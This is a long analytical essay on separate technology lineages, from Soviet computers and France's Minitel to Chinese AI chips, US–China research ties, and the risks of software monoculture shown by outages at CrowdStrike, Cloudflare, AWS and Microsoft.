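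Isolation did the most harm by limiting the software available to Soviet users. Around 1980 the ES designers estimated that 85% of Western users of general-purpose computers had machines with IBM's System/370 architecture, and that these users' application programs had cost about $200 billion. They expected Soviet users' programs to be worth $10 to $12 billion. A separate architecture would have limited Soviet users to this smaller stock of programs, however well the industry worked. But contact with the West ended the separate line, because Soviet planners could choose IBM's architecture for its software only once they knew about that software and thought they could get it. Cappiello links the 1967 decree to a relaxation of American export controls earlier that year, though Dorodnitsyn's commission had already recommended IBM's architecture that January.

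Kuzminsky thinks the Soviet Union needed both ES machines for general work and successors to the BESM-6 for science, and that its main problems were technological. This is a reasonable view, though he doesn't address whether the country could have afforded both. Lebedev's institute later built the Elbrus supercomputers, but only in small numbers.

### France's Minitel

France's Minitel helps separate the effects of small scale from the faults of the Soviet system. French engineers could buy foreign chips and travel freely, but the state telephone authority still built its own national online system. Minitel opened across the country in 1982. The authority lent people a simple terminal with a screen and keyboard, at first mainly to replace the paper telephone directory. The terminal ran no programs itself but connected over the telephone line to services on distant computers. Users paid for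 many of these services through their telephone bills.

Minitel was successful in France, with about 9 million terminals and some 25 million users by the late 1990s, in a population of about 60 million. The French could book trains and check bank accounts from home years before the World Wide Web became public in 1991. But the web worked on any computer and could reach services in any country, while Minitel had few users outside France. The telephone company closed Minitel on 30 June 2012.

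A state monopoly ran Minitel, so it was not purely a product of the market. But it had good components, plenty of services and satisfied customers, and it still lost to the internet, which had far more users. Better factories and planning might therefore have kept a separate Soviet architecture going for longer, but it would still have had the disadvantage of a small share of the world's users. Minitel's success may also have slowed France's move to the internet, a risk that Prime Minister Lionel Jospin warned about in 1997.

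## Are the United States, China and Europe building separate technology trees today?

The Soviet Union gave up its own computer designs largely because IBM's architecture had far more software. A country that wants its own processors has an easier task now, because much of the software that runs servers and AI is open source, so anyone can recompile it for a new machine. China also has a large home market, and since October 2022 American export controls have limited its access to advanced AI chips, which gives Chinese firms a strong reason to buy from one another.

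### Processors and operating systems

Loongson, a Chinese chip company, spent years making processors with MIPS, an American instruction set, before it published its own, LoongArch, in 2021. The two are closely related. Both use simple 32-bit instructions and have 32 general-purpose registers, which hold the numbers a processor is working on. Linux and the standard free compilers have supported LoongArch since 2022, and Loongson added instructions that speed up the translation of x86 programs. LoongArch gives Loongson control of the design, but it is a substitute for MIPS and is not expected to compute in a new way.

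Several Chinese firms use RISC-V, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began in 2010 and let anyone use without paying for a licence. The association that maintains it moved its legal home to Switzerland in 2020 because some members worried about American trade rules. Alibaba designs RISC-V processors, and Nvidia puts small ones inside its graphics chips, so a Chinese move to RISC-V would be to a branch that China shares with its rivals.

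Huawei's operating system, HarmonyOS, has moved further from its Android origins. Huawei lost Google's apps and services in 2019, after the United States restricted exports to it. The first HarmonyOS phones still ran Android apps, but in 2024 Huawei released a version that does not. This version also has a different kernel, the central program that shares out memory and processor time. Android uses the Linux kernel, which runs device drivers and file systems inside the kernel. Huawei's microkernel runs many of these as separate programs, so a crash in one is less likely to crash the rest of the system.

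Apart from China's separate choice of cryptography, HarmonyOS is probably the clearest case of a different design in Chinese computing. But it uses a microkernel, an old idea that carmakers have relied on for years in QNX. HarmonyOS can also still use Linux drivers, and developers write its apps in a language based on Microsoft's TypeScript. According to Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, the open version, OpenHarmony, made Huawei less reliant on a platform that others governed, and other firms can build on it too.

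### Huawei's AI chips

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's GPUs. They have "cube" cores, which multiply matrices, and "vector" cores, which do most of the remaining arithmetic. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) tested one with 28 cube cores and two vector cores per cube core. Huawei therefore built its chips around matrix multiplication, as Google did with its TPUs, and the ideas that lost Hooker's hardware lottery would probably do no better on Ascend than on GPUs.

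Where Ascend does differ, shortages explain most of the difference. Export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as Taiwan's TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. In 2026, Epoch AI compared Huawei's and Nvidia's products, measuring total output in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips, first sold in 2022, with the same rated computing power.

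| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chip compared | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| Peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic (quadrillion operations a second) | 2 | 13.5 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 4 | 8 |
| Assumed price | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Chips in one fast-linked group, systems already shipping | 384 | 72 |
| Estimated AI chip output in 2026 (H100-equivalents) | 880,000 | 23 million |

For each dollar, Nvidia's chip does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic as Huawei's and moves the same amount of data to and from memory. Huawei makes up for its weaker chips by linking more of them, and planned to ship groups of 8,192 by the end of 2026. The 72 chips in an Nvidia group can all exchange data at full speed at the same time. Huawei cannot do this with thousands of chips, so it arranges them in racks of 64, with 16 racks to a pod and eight pods to a group. Traffic between pods may become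 congested, so the software has to keep most data transfers local.

A shortage of fast memory has also shaped Huawei's Ascend 950. A language model first reads the user's text and then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reading needs a lot of arithmetic, while writing needs fast access to memory. Huawei sells one version of the chip for reading, with slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity, and keeps its scarce fast memory for the version for writing. Nvidia also saw an advantage in this approach. In September 2025, it announced a chip with cheaper memory for reading long texts.

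These large groups of chips could in time lead Chinese developers towards different models. Many language models are now a *mixture of experts*, which contains many small networks and sends each token to only a few of them. Spreading the experts over thousands of chips leaves each chip with less to do. Huawei says that 96% of the messages this requires are only two bytes long, so the weaker links between its chips matter less. Developers who design for Ascend may therefore use more experts than they would for Nvidia's chips. American developers use mixtures of experts too, so at first the models would differ mainly in how many experts they have.

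CANN, the software for Huawei's Ascend chips, does the job that CUDA does for Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers it years behind CUDA. When DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, tried to train its R2 model on Ascend, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Shan and Patel, by contrast, call the Huawei ecosystem mature already and expect DeepSeek to use mainly Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027. Part of their evidence is that DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its programming tools on 30 September 2026.

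DeepSeek gave stronger evidence on 1 December, when it published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950 chips. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), DeepSeek said the system was already handling substantial traffic from real users. Over a two-hour period, the average request contained about 98,000 tokens. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then came at about 138 tokens a second.

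These are good speeds, but caching accounts for a large part of them. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) ("DeepSeek opens its Ascend inference code") reports that 97.2% of the input was text stored from earlier requests, so the chips had to process only about 2,800 new tokens in a typical request. At full load, each chip read 930,000 tokens a second including the stored text and 26,000 excluding it. DeepSeek did not say what share of its traffic runs on Ascend.

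Running a model is also easier than training one. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. It leaves open whether the claim is true and how close China is to training its best models at home. There is much stronger evidence that Ascend chips can replace Nvidia's for serving users than for training.

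### The cost of doing without Nvidia

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows the effect of weaker chips on a large site. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity from satellite images in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They identified the cooling equipment on the roofs and worked out how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, and three of them seemed to be operating. They used records of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably inside.

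Cottier and Bye estimated that about 113,000 Ascend chips were running at Horinger, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s (90% range: 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which they rank as the world's largest. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power of Horinger's working computers at 170 megawatts, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives Colossus 2, in Tennessee, about 946. Horinger has 18% of the power but 7% of the computing capacity, so Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt. Electricity is not what limits Horinger. China has plenty of energy and can use more of it to make up for some of the difference, but it also has to make or obtain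 far more chips.

Chinese companies also get computing power by renting it abroad. ServerNews, a Russian site citing the South China Morning Post, reported in October 2026 that remote access to foreign data centres would give China the equivalent of about a million H100s that year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to manufacture that year. Much of China's AI industry was therefore using Nvidia's chips without importing them.

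A rule from BIS, the US export-control agency, took effect on 19 November 2026 and aims to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get round existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or a Chinese parent. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. A data centre that was already serving such customers above this level must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or risk export restrictions.

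The rule could help Huawei, because Chinese developers who lose access to Nvidia's chips abroad will have more reason to adapt their software to Ascend, but they may not find enough Ascend chips to buy. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that Huawei had postponed selling its AI chips abroad. By December, however, its cloud division was offering computing on the Ascend 950 overseas. For now, buyers outside China cannot rely on it for an alternative to Nvidia.

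### Are Chinese and American AI research drifting apart?

Chinese and American models differ less than the two countries' chips do. Almost all are transformers. Chinese companies have more often published their models' *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, so that other people can run and modify the models. In 2024 DeepSeek published a method it had devised for compressing the data that a transformer keeps in memory while it writes. Mistral, a French developer, later built its Large 3 model with much the same design as DeepSeek's V3. In this case, a separate group's useful discovery spread to another developer within about two years.

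Three studies from 2026 measured how closely American and Chinese AI work is connected, and at first their results seem to disagree. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, found little sign that the two were separating. They trained a language model to recognise AI patents and applied it to American patents granted from 1976 to 2023 and Chinese ones from 2010 to 2023. On a labelled test set, 97% of the patents the model marked as AI were AI patents, and it found 91% of the AI patents in the set.

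Fang and colleagues then measured how strongly Chinese patents lean on American ones:

*p* = (citations to US patents ÷ US patents available to cite) ÷ (citations to Chinese patents ÷ Chinese patents available to cite)

If *p* is 1, a Chinese patent is as likely to cite a given American patent as a given Chinese one. Dividing by the number of available patents matters because China's total has grown so fast. In 2023, China granted 183,302 AI patents and the United States 48,197. Fang and colleagues found that *p* had risen fairly steadily since about 2005, and so had the matching figure for American patents that cite Chinese ones. Compared with patents in other fields, Chinese AI patents cite American work more heavily and American AI patents cite Chinese work less heavily. The two countries' AI patents were spread over the branches of AI in much the same way, with planning, vision and hardware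 near the top in both.

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, found the opposite trend in academic papers. They counted how often researchers in each pair of countries wrote together or cited each other in nearly two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021, then compared the counts with those in randomised networks where each country kept roughly the same total number of links. Joint papers and citations between the United States and China grew, but since 2000 they have fallen increasingly far below what the two countries' totals would predict. The size of this gap depends partly on how much the random networks vary, but the divergence remained when they corrected for this and when they used another way of randomising.

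Both results can be right, because they rest on different comparisons. Fang and colleagues compare Chinese citations of American work with Chinese citations of Chinese work, while Gallo and colleagues compare links between the two countries with each country's links to the rest of the world. Suppose Chinese researchers make 100 citations to Chinese work, 50 to American work and 10 to work from elsewhere, and some years later make 1,000, 600 and 400. If the amount of work available to cite grew at the same rate everywhere, American work has gained on Chinese work, going from 50% as many citations to 60% as many. But its share of foreign citations has fallen from 83% to 60%. These numbers are invented, but the two countries could easily be growing more connected by the first measure and less connected by the second.

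Patents and papers also record different activities. Inventors cite earlier patents partly because the law requires it, and patent examiners add more citations, so a citation does not prove that anyone learned from the earlier work. Politics can interrupt the personal contact, visas and funding that people need to write papers together.

Neither study provides much evidence on the export controls of October 2022. Gallo and colleagues counted AI papers only through 2021, and many of the patents granted by 2023 describe inventions from before the controls. Jin and colleagues, who do cover the controls, looked at *forks* on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A fork is a programmer's own copy of a project, often made in order to change it. Around major American policy announcements, forks of language-model projects associated with China rose by 0.143 per project per week, or about one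 extra fork per project every seven weeks. Forks of projects associated with the United States rose by 0.012, or about one every 83 weeks. The difference was largest around controls that directly limited access to advanced chips.

Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese research shifted after 2022 towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models. They describe the controls and these changes as associated, and say a cause is hard to establish. Chinese open models were improving quickly in the same years and would have attracted more programmers anyway. But the timing fits their explanation that people value software they can run and change themselves when foreign chips and services may be withdrawn.

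The United States and China have stayed connected as Chinese work on open models has grown. Programmers in both countries use both countries' models, and Chinese and American researchers mention Chinese open models at similar rates. American patents, however, often name American models but almost never Chinese ones such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers and compliance rules make companies reluctant to disclose that they use Chinese models. If so, patents make the two countries look more separate than they are, and the citation figures of Fang and colleagues may do the same.

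### What would European sovereignty add?

Europe has less computing capacity of its own than the United States or China, and its leaders want more. According to Xinhua, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told EU leaders in Dublin on 13 November 2026 that Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories" (large computing centres) at a cost of about €30 billion. She said the wider goal of technological sovereignty would need at least €500 billion. Later that month the EU's envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030.

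The seven gigafactories would cost a little over €4 billion each, compared with the $6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates Horinger has cost so far. No European company sells AI chips comparable to Nvidia's in large numbers, so the gigafactories will probably use American ones. The gigafactories would let European firms train models without renting from an American cloud provider, but a design flaw in the chips would affect Europe as well as everyone else who uses them.

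Some of Europe's "sovereign" cloud services also change who owns and runs the computers, and which country's courts can give the operators orders, but keep the American design. Bleu, a French company that Orange and Capgemini own, sells Microsoft's cloud software from data centres in France. S3NS, which belongs to the defence company Thales, does the same with Google's. OVHcloud, the largest French provider, differs a little more because it manages its public cloud with OpenStack, an open-source system that began as a joint project of NASA and an American company. It still uses Linux and processors from Intel and AMD.

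A European copy of an existing cloud service therefore adds a separate owner but little variety in design. It protects customers if a foreign government orders a supplier to cut them off, or if a foreign owner raises prices. Because Bleu has its own staff, an error by Microsoft's operators need not affect it. Similarly, China escaped the CrowdStrike outage by using other security software on the same Windows operating system. But a copy does not protect anyone from a flaw in the shared code, and it gives engineers little chance to discover a better design.

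ScienceBlog's *Three AI Superpowers Are Developing Incompatible Technologies That May Never Converge* describes a study that sees a much deeper split. Lin Jingyu, Hua Pei and Ying Guang-Guo of South China Normal University compared policy documents, patents, chip supply chains and the test scores of 13 AI models. They concluded that the United States aims for rapid innovation, China for wide deployment and Europe for regulation, and that path dependence may make some of the differences irreversible. Different rules on safety certification and data could indeed make a product that is legal in one region unsaleable in another. But these are differences in what governments want, and the study's evidence about the technology points the other way. The models took the same tests and got similar scores, from 89 out of 100 for France's Mistral Large 2 to 95 for GPT-4. (All of these models are now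 well out of date.)

European research is also divided. Gallo and colleagues found that Britain and Germany were moving closer to the United States and away from China, while France, Italy and the Netherlands were moving closer to both. The largest European producers of AI papers work with their smaller neighbours more than expected by chance, but not with one another.

Europe's most distinctive technology is an essential part of the American technology tree. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the smallest transistors. TSMC uses them to make Nvidia's chips, and export controls keep them out of China. Supplying these machines gives Europe influence, but it does not mean Europe has a separate technology tree.

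### What still joins the trees

China's AI chip industry is not fully separate, because in 2026 it would still lose a good deal without foreign suppliers. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, which found processor dies from TSMC and memory from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, about 510,000 of them (a third) with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. It expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese-made fast memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

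American companies depend on China much less for their AI chips, but American researchers and programmers would lose open models that many of them use. Researchers on both sides would have fewer papers to read, and countries that work with both could no longer pass ideas between them. China could manage alone fairly easily for instruction sets by using LoongArch, although its servers would still run Linux, which programmers all over the world maintain.

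The software that makes Ascend useful also helps connect it to Nvidia. The code DeepSeek published in December runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips as well as on Ascend. This gateway technology lets Chinese developers use whichever chips are available, but any mistake in the code that both versions share would affect both kinds of chip.

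## What happens to risk when everyone runs the same software?

A fault at a shared supplier can stop everyone who depends on it. A second supplier makes a total failure much rarer, but it doesn't reduce the average share of customers affected. If any supplier has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and two suppliers with half the customers each would fail independently, then splitting the market between them cuts the chance that both fail in the same year to 0.01%, while the average share of customers affected each year stays at 1%.

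| Yearly chance or average | One supplier | Two suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Every customer is down | 1% | 0.01% |
| At least some customers are down | 1% | 1.99% |
| Average share of customers down | 1% | 1% |
| Two customers picked at random are both down | 1% | about 0.5% |
| At least one of those two is down | 1% | about 1.5% |

With two suppliers, failures happen about twice as often, but each usually affects only half the customers. With ten, at least one supplier would fail in almost 10% of years, usually affecting a tenth of the customers. Diversity is therefore worthwhile only where a simultaneous failure does more harm than the same failures would do separately.

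Whether a second software supplier reduces risk depends on whether the organizations using the software can replace one another or have to work together. Two pharmacies in a small town can stand in for each other, so the town is in trouble only when both are down, and using different suppliers halves the chance of that. Two offices that have to exchange messages are in trouble when either is down, so using different suppliers raises their risk by half.

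Limited repair capacity can also make simultaneous failures more damaging. If 1,000 computers fail at once and a firm's technicians can fix 100 a day, the last one waits ten days and the firm loses 5,500 computer-days. If half of them fail in March and the other half in June, it loses 3,000. *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management* models a firm that chooses how much to spend on security, repairs and varied software. The firm's expected loss is higher when all its computers run the same software, so varied software can be worthwhile even for a firm that cares only about its average loss. Insurance, which spreads losses without reducing them, appeals only to firms that dislike risk.

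### The 2003 warning about Windows

Geer, Schneier and five other security specialists wrote *CyberInsecurity* in September 2003 for a trade association that had warned about software monopolies during the American antitrust case against Microsoft. Windows then made up 94% of the consumer client software (software that runs on people's own machines) sold in the United States.

The paper described two kinds of attack that could endanger a whole country. The first is on something unique and essential, such as the computers that control air traffic, which a government can protect if it spends enough. The second is a cascade, in which each compromised computer attacks others. Worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next, work like this. Backup computers don't help against a worm if they have the same flaw. The Nimda and Slammer worms spread fast because it was easy to predict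 what kind of computer they would reach.

A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why market share matters. If an infected computer tries to infect an average of 1.5 others before somebody cleans it, and 94% of computers are vulnerable, it infects 1.4 and the worm spreads. If only half are vulnerable, it infects 0.75 and the worm dies out. Geer and his colleagues proposed roughly this limit when they recommended that no operating system run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or in government. A worm that tries thousands of machines before anyone notices would still spread under that limit, but it could infect at most half of the computers.

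Geer and his co-authors also wanted Microsoft to sell Office for other operating systems and to publish the details that rivals needed to work with its products, because lock-in kept the monoculture going. Their estimate that Microsoft's systems had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as competitors' is much weaker. They assumed that flaws grow with the square of a program's size and that Microsoft's programs were four to six times larger, but did not count any flaws. CRN's *Security Guru* reports that Geer's employer, @stake, which had Microsoft as a major client, fired him after the paper came out.

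The main reply was that uniform systems are cheaper to run and easier to defend. Dave Aucsmith pointed out in Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003) that firms standardise to save on buying, operating and maintaining computers, and that a firm with its own specialised programs would need a version for each system it ran. Airlines also standardise their fleets, even though a design fault could ground every aircraft of one type. This is a good argument for standardising within one airline but a weaker one for standardising across the industry, because passengers are better protected if different airlines fly different aircraft, even when each airline has only one type.

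By 2010 Schneier thought the argument against software monoculture, which he had helped to make, had three basic flaws. First, computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, antivirus programs and settings, and the Storm worm infected only 1 to 10 million of its more than a billion possible victims. Second, variety takes money and expertise, so one system locked down by experts is far safer than two maintained by less skilled staff. Third, two systems are not much variety compared with hundreds of kinds of potato, and adding a second gives an attacker who needs only one way into a network two to try. Schneier still called monoculture dangerous but thought protecting existing systems was more important.

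The Slammer worm offers some evidence for each side. Microsoft had released a single patch for everyone six months before the worm struck, but many people had not installed it. In a later ACM Queue article, Geer accepts that making all computers alike and making them all different both have advantages.

In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (2009) considered how attackers would react and concluded that a monoculture is a sensible defence if it comes with automated diversity, which makes copies of the same program differ, as in Windows Vista. Automated diversity gives little protection against suppliers' own mistakes, which caused the largest failures of the past few years.

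### Updates that reach everyone at once

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, watches for attacks from inside the Windows kernel, so a crash in Falcon crashes the whole computer. CrowdStrike also sends it small files that describe new methods of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that files of one type had 21 fields, while the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the earlier files had a wildcard in the last field, which matches any value. On 19 July 2024, a new file had a specific value to match in that field. The program tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

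CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes, the file reached 8.5 million machines. Mac and Linux computers were unaffected. The number of Windows machines running Falcon did not return to about 99% of its earlier level until 29 July.

The insurer Parametrix, in *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), estimated direct losses for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. The average loss per company ranged from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. Parametrix expected insurance to cover no more than 10 to 20% of the total, because companies had agreed to bear large losses themselves and their policies had low limits. Gorelick (2024) reported that two other insurance-industry firms also expected most of the damage to be uninsured.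 Insurance is least suited to an outage that hits a large share of clients on one morning, because it relies on premiums from unaffected clients to pay the claims of the others.

Falcon was the same everywhere, but automatic updating caused most of the damage. Although cautious customers had chosen to run an older version of the program, that setting did not apply to the small files, so their machines crashed too. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the machines and watched what happened, only about 85,000 would have crashed. The company now releases these files in stages and lets customers decide when to take them. A staged release cheaply provides some of the benefit of diversity, because for a few hours or days the machines are not all the same.

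China avoided nearly all of this because its firms hardly used Falcon. Feng's *CrowdStrike-Microsoft outage* cites a report by the Chinese security company QAX, which put the number of affected installations there in the "tens of thousands", or around 1% of the world total at most. Chinese firms were under political pressure to buy domestic software, and they also had little use for the product. NBC Chicago quotes Rich Bishop, whose company publishes foreign software in China, saying that many of the threats CrowdStrike guards against come from China. Likewise, a bad update from one of China's own large suppliers could stop Chinese offices while American ones carried on. As with the two suppliers in the table, this separation gives the world smaller but more frequent failures.

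Cloudflare, which protects websites and speeds them up, made a similar mistake on 18 November 2025. The company handles roughly 20% of the world's internet traffic, according to ThaiCERT's *Cloudflare Outage Causes Global Internet Disruption* (2025). One of its services uses a file of about 60 characteristics, renewed every few minutes, to estimate whether each visitor to a site is a person or a program. According to *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), an unrelated change to a database's permissions filled this file with duplicates. The file then exceeded 200 entries, the limit in the software that handles traffic, and the software failed.

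Most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the trouble began, and everything worked after less than six. Cloudflare later gave the length of the serious part as two hours and ten minutes, which doesn't match its own timeline. The company was then moving customers to a new version of the software, so the accident also showed how two versions handled the same bad file. Customers on the new version got error pages. On the old version, traffic kept flowing, but every visitor received the score of a likely bot, so sites that block bots turned real people away. Customers on the old version who did not use the scores noticed nothing.

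On 5 December Cloudflare failed again, disrupting 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Both outages, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), followed a change of settings that the company sent to the whole world within seconds, although it released new software in stages, starting with its own employees. Cloudflare promised to treat settings like software by the end of March 2026. In February a clean-up program misread an empty value as an instruction to remove everything, and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses. The repair took six hours.

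Staged releases are the right remedy for both of the 2025 failures, but they do not protect customers from a fault that gets past every stage. For this reason, Krebs on Security's *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (2025) relays advice to use more than one company for DNS, the system that translates domain names into numerical addresses, and to divide applications so that one provider's failure does not bring down the rest.

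### Too many customers in one place

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, had an outage on 20 October 2025 (19 October in Pacific time, which AWS uses in its own account). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to the program that updates the DNS addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

AWS ran three copies of this program in separate locations so that losing one would not matter. One copy became unusually slow and wrote an old set of addresses over a newer one. Another copy had just installed the newest set and was clearing out old ones, so it deleted the set that the slow copy had put back. This left DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region with no address, and the program could not repair the record without human help.

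Engineers restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted fourteen and a half. While DynamoDB was unreachable, AWS's servers lost contact with the system that manages them. They all had to register again at once, and there were so many that the registrations timed out and the system had to restart them. Heise's *AWS Outage* (2025) notes that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. AWS did not say what the outage cost its customers.

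The damage here came from concentration of supply, because a great many services ran in one region of one company. The three copies gave no protection, as *CyberInsecurity* would have predicted, and this fault could not have happened with only one copy. Customers who kept copies of their tables in other regions could keep using them. Keeping such copies is the cheapest sensible remedy for essential services, though it requires checking for hidden links between regions. Some customers of Redshift, another AWS database, were temporarily unable to log in anywhere in the world because their logins relied on a service in Virginia.

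Microsoft's outage of November 2026 was larger. Slashdot's *Microsoft's Global Outage May Be Worse Than Amazon's Or Crowdstrike's, Expert Says* (2026) dates its start to the middle of Thursday 12 November. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, reports that it lasted over 24 hours and took down Outlook, Teams, SharePoint and dozens of other services. Affected users included banks, pharmacies and county sheriffs, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft outage exposes global reliance on core tech providers* (2026). Microsoft blamed a recent update to its servers, a bug that overwhelmed them, and an unrelated shortage of server capacity.

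The update seems to have helped start the trouble, but concentration explains why the trouble reached so far. A firm that gets its email, meetings, documents and AI assistant from one company loses them together. Splitting the staff between two email systems would not help much, because the two groups would still have to exchange messages. A simple backup channel for everyone, with copies of important documents stored elsewhere, would be more useful.

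Systems at Workday, Chase Bank, United Airlines and Apple also failed in the same week, and the Federal Aviation Administration halted flights nationwide (Kaur, 2026, *What is ‘the jackpot’?*). Nield (2026), in *Plan for more disruption, not less*, calls it the worst week of major outages in 13 years and finds that AI cyberattacks were not to blame. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) estimates that the Microsoft outage and the other recent ones cost the United States over $6 billion. This can't be compared directly with the $5.4 billion for CrowdStrike, which covers one event and only the largest companies.

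The halt to flights is a difficult case for supporters of diversity, because L3Harris Technologies attributed the network shutdown behind it to an incompatibility between two types of router, the machines that direct traffic through a network. Using two kinds of equipment protects a network if either can do the whole job. If they have to work together, the connection between them is another possible point of failure.

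Varied software also does not protect against physical damage. In March 2026 drone strikes cut power to AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. In October a faulty underground cable cut the main power supply to a Google data centre in London, which disrupted Royal Mail, several banks and other customers for about six hours. The only protection against such events is to run services in more than one place.

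### Why buyers choose the common product

Buyers often choose the most popular products even though shared failures are expensive. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a blog on technology policy, explains this with the "monoculture penalty", the extra danger of using a popular product. A popular product attracts more attackers, and an infection spreads faster among its users. Buyers consider their own share of this penalty, and some will choose a less common product because of it. But each new user also raises the penalty for all the existing users, and nobody charges the new user for that increase.

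Suppose the common product saves a firm $50,000 a year, and each user adds $200 a year to every other user's expected losses. No single firm has a reason to stay out while the saving exceeds its own expected losses, so firms will keep joining until there are about 250 of them. At that point the expected losses cancel the saving and almost nobody gains. If only about 125 firms had joined, each would have been about $25,000 a year better off, or about $3 million a year in total.

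Real markets are more complicated, because a new user can also make a product more valuable to its other users, as in Arthur's model. If this benefit is large enough to outweigh the shared risk, everyone may be right to choose the same product. Freedom to Tinker allows for this possibility. It also notes that different products may offer compatibility without the shared risk if they can read the same files and exchange the same messages.

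Competition gives companies another reason to run the same software as their rivals. An airline whose computers fail alone loses passengers to other airlines. If its rivals fail at the same moment, the passengers have nowhere else to go, and the managers can point out that everyone else made the same choice. A simultaneous failure may therefore embarrass the airline less, even though it is the worst kind for travellers.

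Firms have some reason of their own to diversify, since a large firm with only one kind of computer faces long queues for repairs when they all fail at once. But a dentist with four computers can't sensibly run two systems. To protect a country's dentists, different practices would have to choose different systems, and each practice would get little of the benefit. Geer and his colleagues concluded that governments had to step in, starting with their own purchases. Insurers could in principle help by charging more to clients who depend on the same suppliers as everyone else, though their policies did not cover most of the losses from the CrowdStrike outage.

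### What changes when AI can find the flaws

Users of rare systems have long had some protection because attacking them was seldom worth the effort. Suppose that finding a usable flaw costs $100,000 and each victim is worth $10 to the attacker. An attack is then profitable only if the product has more than 10,000 users. If AI reduces the cost to $1,000, attacking any product with more than 100 users becomes profitable.

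This has become a practical concern since April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

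Defenders can use the same tools, and widely used products have an advantage because they spread the cost over more users. A search for flaws that costs $1 million comes to 10 cents per user for a product with 10 million users, but $1,000 per user for one with a thousand. AI makes the search cheaper for both, so makers of small products can afford more checking than before. Somebody still has to write, test and distribute the repairs, and a small product may have one or two people to do this. Widely shared code is a more attractive target because one flaw exposes many machines, but more people are also working to repair it.

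Faster attacks also make it riskier to wait before installing a repair. Attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of a program, and AI should speed this up. A six-month delay was careless in the days of Slammer, and a week may soon be too long. But releasing repairs faster leaves less time to find out whether they do harm. Cloudflare's failure in December 2025 began with a hurried change to protect its customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The best compromise is probably to release repairs in stages that last hours instead of weeks, and to return automatically to the old version when errors rise.

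When software flaws are easy to find, a single buyer has more reason to choose the popular, well-maintained product. A country still has reason to want a second product in wide use, if its flaws are different, because an attack on the first would leave the second running. But the second product is now harder to keep safe, so fewer buyers will choose it unless somebody else helps pay for its upkeep.

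## Do separately built systems fail independently?

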